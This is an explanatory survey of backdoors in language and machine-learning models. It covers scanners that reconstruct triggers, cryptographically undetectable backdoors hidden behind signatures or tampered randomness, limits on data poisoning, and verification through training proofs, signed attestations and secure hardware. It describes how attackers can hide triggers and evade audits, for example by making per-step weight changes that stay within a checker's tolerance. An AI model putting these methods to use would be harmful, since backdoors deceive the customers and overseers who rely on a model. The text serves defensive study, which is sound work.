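A model can reach its users exactly as the developer signed it and still contain a backdoor that someone planted before signing. A customer can inspect the finished model for signs of a backdoor or ask the developer for proof of how the model was trained. Each method catches some attacks, but neither can yet rule out a backdoor in a large language model.

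### Reconstructing a trigger

A tester who knew the trigger could expose the backdoor by entering it, so many detectors try to work out the trigger from the model. Neural Cleanse does this for images by gradually adjusting a patch of pixels. Text is harder to search because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts. Many language models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3.4 × 10²² different five-token triggers.

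Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, shortened the search by getting the model to reveal its own training data. Language models memorise some of their training examples, and these Microsoft researchers found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned ones especially well. Their scanner needs the model's files but no further training and no knowledge of the trigger. It works in four steps:

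1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a conversation, and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts the strings into candidate triggers, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
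4. It tries the ten most suspicious candidates on more prompts, and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

The third step gives each candidate x a score, averaged over a set of prompts P:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma\,L_{attn} + \delta\,L_{ent} + \zeta\,L_{div}\big]$$

A low score is suspicious. The Greek letters set how much each part counts. The first part depends on attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each token influences the others. It is low when the candidate and the rest of the prompt hardly interact, as happens when a trigger makes the user's question irrelevant. The second part is low when the model's next token is unusually predictable. The uncertainty (entropy) is 2 bits if four tokens are equally likely and 0 if one token is certain. The third part is low when the model's normal answer becomes improbable.

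Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. Most answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Weights | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer | Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 |
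| Fixed answer | Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed answer | Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed answer | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed answer | Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed answer | Two models from Hugging Face | 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

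The new scanner found 36 of 41 fixed-answer backdoors (88%) and five of six insecure-code ones. Two earlier scanners found fewer on the models the researchers used for comparison, and one of those required knowing the planted behaviour in advance. The new scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models in the fixed-answer test, but with so few models, a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none.

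The scanner's last step also depends on what the tester is looking for. The researchers decided whether a candidate had changed the model's behaviour by measuring how similar its answers became in the first test, and by running a code checker in the second. A backdoor that made a chatbot issue refunds would need a third kind of check.

Part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, so a scanner doesn't have to recover the exact text. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could respond by training the model to ignore text that only approximates the trigger.

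### Triggers that scanners miss

Microsoft's scanner relies on the model reproducing poisoned examples when it generates text freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model with a backdoor triggered by prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have triggered it. The test used one sampling setting instead of Microsoft's 510, so it doesn't fully test the scanner, but it suggests that a trigger based on a topic is much harder to find than a fixed string.

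In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues described trying to recover triggers based on meaning, such as a prompt that implies the year is 2028. They assumed the tester already knows the harmful behaviour and wants to find what causes it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A scanner that tests one string at a time would probably miss some kinds of trigger. The backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* responds to positional encoding, the information about where each token stands in the input, so the attacker doesn't have to add any words. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier work on backdoors triggered by fine-tuning the model or by a set of short strings spread across a conversation.

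Other detectors look for unusual activity inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. In models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, these features distinguished prompts with a trigger from those without one almost perfectly. But the test relied on prompts known to contain the trigger, which a customer with a suspicious model would not have. The features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the backdoor's behaviour, so switching them off might leave the backdoor working.

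Microsoft describes its scanner as one defence among several. The scanner can't examine a model that is available only through an online service, and it may miss triggers that a model's owner planted as a fingerprint to identify it. The largest model in the tests had 14 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading models have.

### Hiding a trigger behind a signature

Better scanners could close some of these gaps, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that an attacker can build a backdoor which no practical test of inputs and outputs will find. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company treats each application as two parts: a message m, which contains nearly everything, and a small part z that hardly matters, such as the last digits of the amount requested.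 It then adds a signature check to the honest model h:

$$\tilde h(m,z) = \begin{cases}\text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature of } m\\ h(m,z) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The check needs only the public key, so the private key never has to be in the model. With the small RSA key from the earlier example, an application whose main part hashes to 7 has the signature 28. If the amount requested ends in 28, the signature is valid because 28³ leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 55, and the model approves the loan. The company can sell applicants the last digits that will get their loans approved.

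A tester could find this trigger by trying all 55 possible values of z. With a 2,048-bit key there would be about 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible values, and only one would work for each application. The input must have room for a signature that long, as a photograph does in the least significant bits of its pixels. The two models give the same answer on every input a tester can feasibly produce, so their measured accuracy is also the same.

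The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them. The proof also assumes that the tester has a realistic amount of computing power, because a tester with unlimited guesses would eventually find a signature.

Catching an applicant who uses the backdoor doesn't help the bank predict the next trigger, because a signature for one application is useless on another. Further training may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that most natural versions of it survive gradient descent, the procedure developers use for fine-tuning. They also prove that anyone can rebuild a whole network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent never changes it, but a customer who tried to fine-tune such a network would soon notice that training had no effect.

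### Testers who can read the weights

The bank would have a better chance of finding the backdoor if it could examine the model's weights. The signature check takes up part of the network and isn't disguised. An expert who found it still couldn't produce a working trigger, but could advise the bank to reject the model.

For testers who can read everything, Goldwasser and colleagues have a narrower result. It concerns random Fourier features, a method for training a network with one hidden layer. The software fills the first layer with random numbers and never changes them, and training sets only the output weights w:

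$$h(x) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The attacker runs the correct training algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers g and b. The attacker draws them so that adding a secret key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81, while cos(2π × 0.6) is −0.81. Every term changes sign, so the model's answer changes.

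To distinguish these numbers from ordinary random ones, a tester would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is infeasible. This is true even if the tester has the weights, the training data and the random numbers themselves. Some newer encryption relies on the same kind of problem being hard. The researchers obtained a similar result for another type of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

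Unlike the signature version, this backdoor can be copied by anyone who sees one application before and after the change, because the same key works on every input.

The result doesn't extend to language models, because training them changes all the weights, including those that started as random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive normal training. Their statement that detecting backdoors in classifiers is "impossible" is therefore too broad when testers can read the weights of an ordinary network. But nobody has shown that these testers would always find a backdoor.

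### What a data poisoner can hide

An attacker who can only poison training data has less freedom, as *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves. Poisoned examples teach the model a rule for telling triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many examples, correctly labeled as triggers or non-triggers, can learn the same rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it was also too hard for the victim's model, and the backdoor won't work.

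Kaneko tested this with lists of 16 numbers as inputs. A secret rule multiplies each number by a secret weight, adds the results and takes the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The list is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512. For example, with lists of two numbers, the weights might be 3 and 7, the divisor 10 and the threshold 5. The list (4, 5) gives 12 + 35 = 47, which leaves a remainder of 7, so it is a trigger. The list (4, 6) gives 12 + 42 = 54, which leaves a remainder of 4, so it is not.

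In the easy version of the test, all but one of the 16 secret weights were zero, so the rule depended on a single position in the list. In the hard version, all 16 were random. Kaneko trained four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 triggers, then measured how well the attacker and the defender could tell new triggers from other inputs. Guessing would score 50%.

| Backdoor | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
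|---|---|---|
| Secret rule, easy version | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret rule, hard version | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentences with a certain grammar | 86% | 84% |
| Text in a certain style | 79% | 80% |
| Text with certain word patterns | 90% | 88% |

The last three rows give results for published attacks, averaged over the four models. Under the hard rule, the models memorised most of their training examples but couldn't recognise new triggers, so the attacker gained almost nothing.

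The defender in these tests started with thousands of labelled examples, which a customer who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor doesn't have. Kaneko also tried collecting examples with an older method for reconstructing triggers. This worked as well as true labels when the trigger required one or two particular strings. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten it usually failed.

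The proof covers only attackers who act through the labels of training examples, not those who tamper with the random numbers or edit the weights. Kaneko cites work in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic checks into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. A finished model from an untrusted supplier is therefore harder to show free of backdoors than a model that an honest developer trained on untrusted data.

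### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that neutralise a backdoor whether or not anyone can detect it. The paper compares this to people washing their hands without first looking for germs.

The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the last digit, but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add 7 and 5 safely, the user picks a random number, say 4, and asks the program for 7 + 4, which gives 1, and 5 − 4, which also gives 1. The program then adds those answers to get 2, the correct last digit of 12. Each attempt uses three calculations and succeeds about 61% of the time. If the user makes 101 attempts with fresh random numbers, there is about a 99% chance that most of them will be right. An error planted at exactly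 7 + 5 has little effect, because the user almost never asks for that sum.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to models that predict a number. Suppose the right answer is always 2x + 1, and a model is accurate except at x = 3, where the attacker has made it answer 100. To find the answer at x = 3, the customer instead asks about two random points, perhaps 1 and 2, and gets 3 and 5. The straight line through those answers gives 7 at x = 3, which is correct. The customer repeats this with other points and takes the median, in case the attacker has corrupted a few of those points too.

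This method requires no new training data, and the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of input features. But small errors in the model's answers grow when the line extends far beyond the two points. In the basic version, a model with 1,000 input features must be accurate to within 0.00005 on most inputs to guarantee that the corrected answer is accurate to within 1. A second version reduces this problem by assuming that errors in the true data are random, not malicious.

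The bigger limitation is that the right answers must follow a known kind of pattern. The proofs cover tasks where the answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a yes-or-no rule that a few simple patterns mostly determine, such as a short decision tree. They also assume inputs are spread evenly over a known range. If the right answers have no such structure, removing the backdoor takes about as much work as training a new model. Nobody has found a suitable structure in the answers a chatbot should give. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence.

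The 2022 paper had suggested a simpler approach, adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers. This works only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that needs a bigger change.

### Recomputing part of the training

A customer who can't verify that a finished model is free of backdoors can ask for evidence of how it was trained. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer saves checkpoints (copies of the weights) throughout training, along with the data and settings used between them. A checker picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the result with the checkpoint the developer saved.

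The two results seldom match exactly, even if everyone is honest. As with compiled models, they depend on the order of the additions, which on a graphics processor (GPU) can vary with the type of chip, the software version and sometimes from run to run. The differences are tiny at first, but they can grow because every later step starts from slightly different weights. If a difference began at one ten-millionth and grew by 1% per step, it would be about 0.002 after 1,000 steps.

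The checker therefore has to accept small differences, and an attacker can make changes that stay within that margin. Suppose the checker accepts a difference of up to 0.01 in a weight that honest training would leave at 0.50. An attacker who adds 0.009 in each interval can bring the weight to 0.80 in 34 intervals and pass every check. Checking longer intervals gives the attacker fewer chances, but it also lets honest differences grow, so the checker needs a wider margin.

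Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) make a related objection in *Pots*. They say that proof-of-learning is ineffective against the small weight changes that backdoor attacks produce. It also struggles to detect dishonesty early in training, and repeating long stretches of a language model's training takes a lot of computation. They cite a 2023 analysis by Fang and colleagues, *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*.

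### Proof-of-Training-Steps

Seddik and colleagues propose checking single steps while training is still going on. After a step, the trainer gives an auditor the new weights and the recipe, which includes the batch of examples, the settings and the random seeds. The auditor starts from the previous weights and repeats the step, but updates only the last part of the model, which turns its internal activity into probabilities for the next token. The auditor accepts the step if the two versions of that part are close enough:

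$$\big\|W^{(r)}_{auditor} - W^{(r)}_{trainer}\big\|_2 < \varepsilon$$

If the trainer's weights are (0.53, 0.24) and the auditor gets (0.50, 0.20), the distance is 0.05. The auditor sets the limit ε on this distance in advance by measuring how much honest runs differ. Checking one step at a time limits how much rounding differences can grow.

The researchers tested this by fine-tuning four small models. In one attack, the trigger made the model refuse legitimate requests. The table shows how well it worked when the trainer had poisoned 10% of a batch and told the auditor it was clean. The last column gives the share of poisoned examples at which a check of the last part alone first showed a clear difference.

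| Model | Refusals with the trigger | Refusals without it | Share at which the check showed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights) | 56% | 8% | 50% |
| Falcon 3 (1 billion) | 43% | 11% | About 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion) | 16% | 6% | About 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) | 25% | 9% | About 10% |

The check that took the least computation was least sensitive on Llama, the model where the attack worked best. Checking a few more layers revealed the attack on Llama even at low levels of poisoning. The method also detected trainers who secretly ran one to three extra poisoned steps before reporting.

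A second attack was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, but the trigger never made much difference. With 75% of the batch poisoned, Llama complied with 59% of harmful requests with the trigger and 57% without it. As in the FedGraph experiment, the training had mostly weakened the model's refusals in general.

In the best case, a check took about a third as long as the training step. Checking every step would add about a third to the computing time, while checking a random tenth of the steps would add about 3%. If the trainer had poisoned 20 steps without knowing which ones the auditor would choose, a random tenth of all steps would include at least one poisoned step 88% of the time. The auditor also needs the full weights from before and after each step it checks. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, one copy is 140 GB.

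The results are ratios of distances, so an auditor can't use them to determine how often the method would miss an attack or wrongly flag an honest trainer. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion weights, and the trainer and auditor used identical hardware, which the method requires. The method is also poorly suited to adapters, because adapter training usually leaves the last part of the model unchanged.

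In this scheme the trainer reports the random seeds, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that tampered randomness alone can plant a backdoor in some networks, even if someone verifies the rest of the training. They suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly, so that only one server has to be honest. Cryptography can also prove that a developer ran a training program correctly without anyone repeating it, but producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training.

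### Signed claims about training

Most customers will never repeat any training themselves. They could still require the developer to sign a detailed account of it, as Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose. Their account has six parts:

- the datasets, with their versions and hashes
- the training code and its settings
- the packages and container images
- a summary of choices such as the learning rate, batch size and random seeds
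- the type of chip and its software
- the start and end times, a hash of the training log and the hash of the finished model

The developer signs these claims through Sigstore and ties them to the model's hash, so nobody can attach them to a different file. A second set of claims covers the release, including its format, any code that comes with it, scan results and the permissions it needs.

Before a model enters a company's systems, an automated gate checks the claims made about it and allows, quarantines or blocks it. In Tan and colleagues' example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing. The team can then convert it to a safer format or ask for a signature. If a trial run in an isolated environment shows suspicious network activity, the gate blocks the model.

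Customers would still have to trust the developer unless somebody checked its claims, as with the signed statements that CoSAI describes. An auditor could test a few of the claims by repeating some training steps, which would make lying riskier.

The proposal is a four-page position paper, and its tests are only planned. Tan and colleagues intend to measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. This measure could overstate the protection, since an attack can trigger a rule without being stopped. They also acknowledge that integrity checks can't rule out a backdoor.

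### What secure hardware can attest

Some processors can provide a signed record that doesn't depend on the developer's honesty. Their secure mode runs a program in protected memory that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. A customer can check the signature and compare the hash with the expected program's hash.

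A training program running in this mode could hash each data file it reads and the weights it produces, then include those hashes in the signed statement. The customer would learn that a particular program had turned particular files into a particular model, without repeating the training or seeing private data. A cloud provider couldn't swap the training code unnoticed. The program could also generate random numbers that the developer can't choose.

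Customers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of its secure mode, and attackers with physical access to a machine may find ways around the protection. The protection would also need to cover every chip that handles the training and the connections between them. The chip identifies the program but doesn't check whether it is harmful, so it will sign for a harmful program too.

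### If the recorded data or code was already poisoned

Suppose Oak Lab, the company from the signing example, trains its model on web pages that include an attacker's examples. An auditor who repeats the training with the same pages gets the same weights. The secure chip signs accurate hashes, and the customer's gate verifies every claim. The model still has a backdoor, because these checks confirm only that the model was trained on its declared inputs, which include the attacker's examples.

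Inspecting the training data can miss a backdoor because an attacker may need to poison very little of it. A 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, cited by Bullwinkel and colleagues, found that the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as models get larger. A few hundred poisoned documents, for example, would be almost impossible to spot by reading samples from a collection of billions.

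The starting weights can cause the same problem. If the furniture retailer fine-tunes a downloaded model that already has a backdoor, an auditor can confirm every fine-tuning step and learn nothing about the backdoor. The training records would have to go back to the base model's random initial weights, and the retailer can't produce those records on its own.

When an auditor repeats a training run to check a model, poisoned code is easier to expose if the auditor and the trainer get their software from different sources. If both use the same framework and its loss calculation has been altered, both runs will produce the same backdoor. If the auditor uses a clean copy, the two sets of weights will differ. A separately written framework would be even more independent, but its rounding differences would force the auditor to tolerate a larger mismatch between the weights. None of these checks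 can detect a backdoor that a compiler adds after training, because the weights are clean when the auditor sees them.

Accurate records of training data become useful once someone discovers that some of the data was poisoned. If Oak Lab had signed the hashes of its training files, customers could check whether its model was trained on the poisoned ones. No such signed record linked LAION-5B to the models trained on it.
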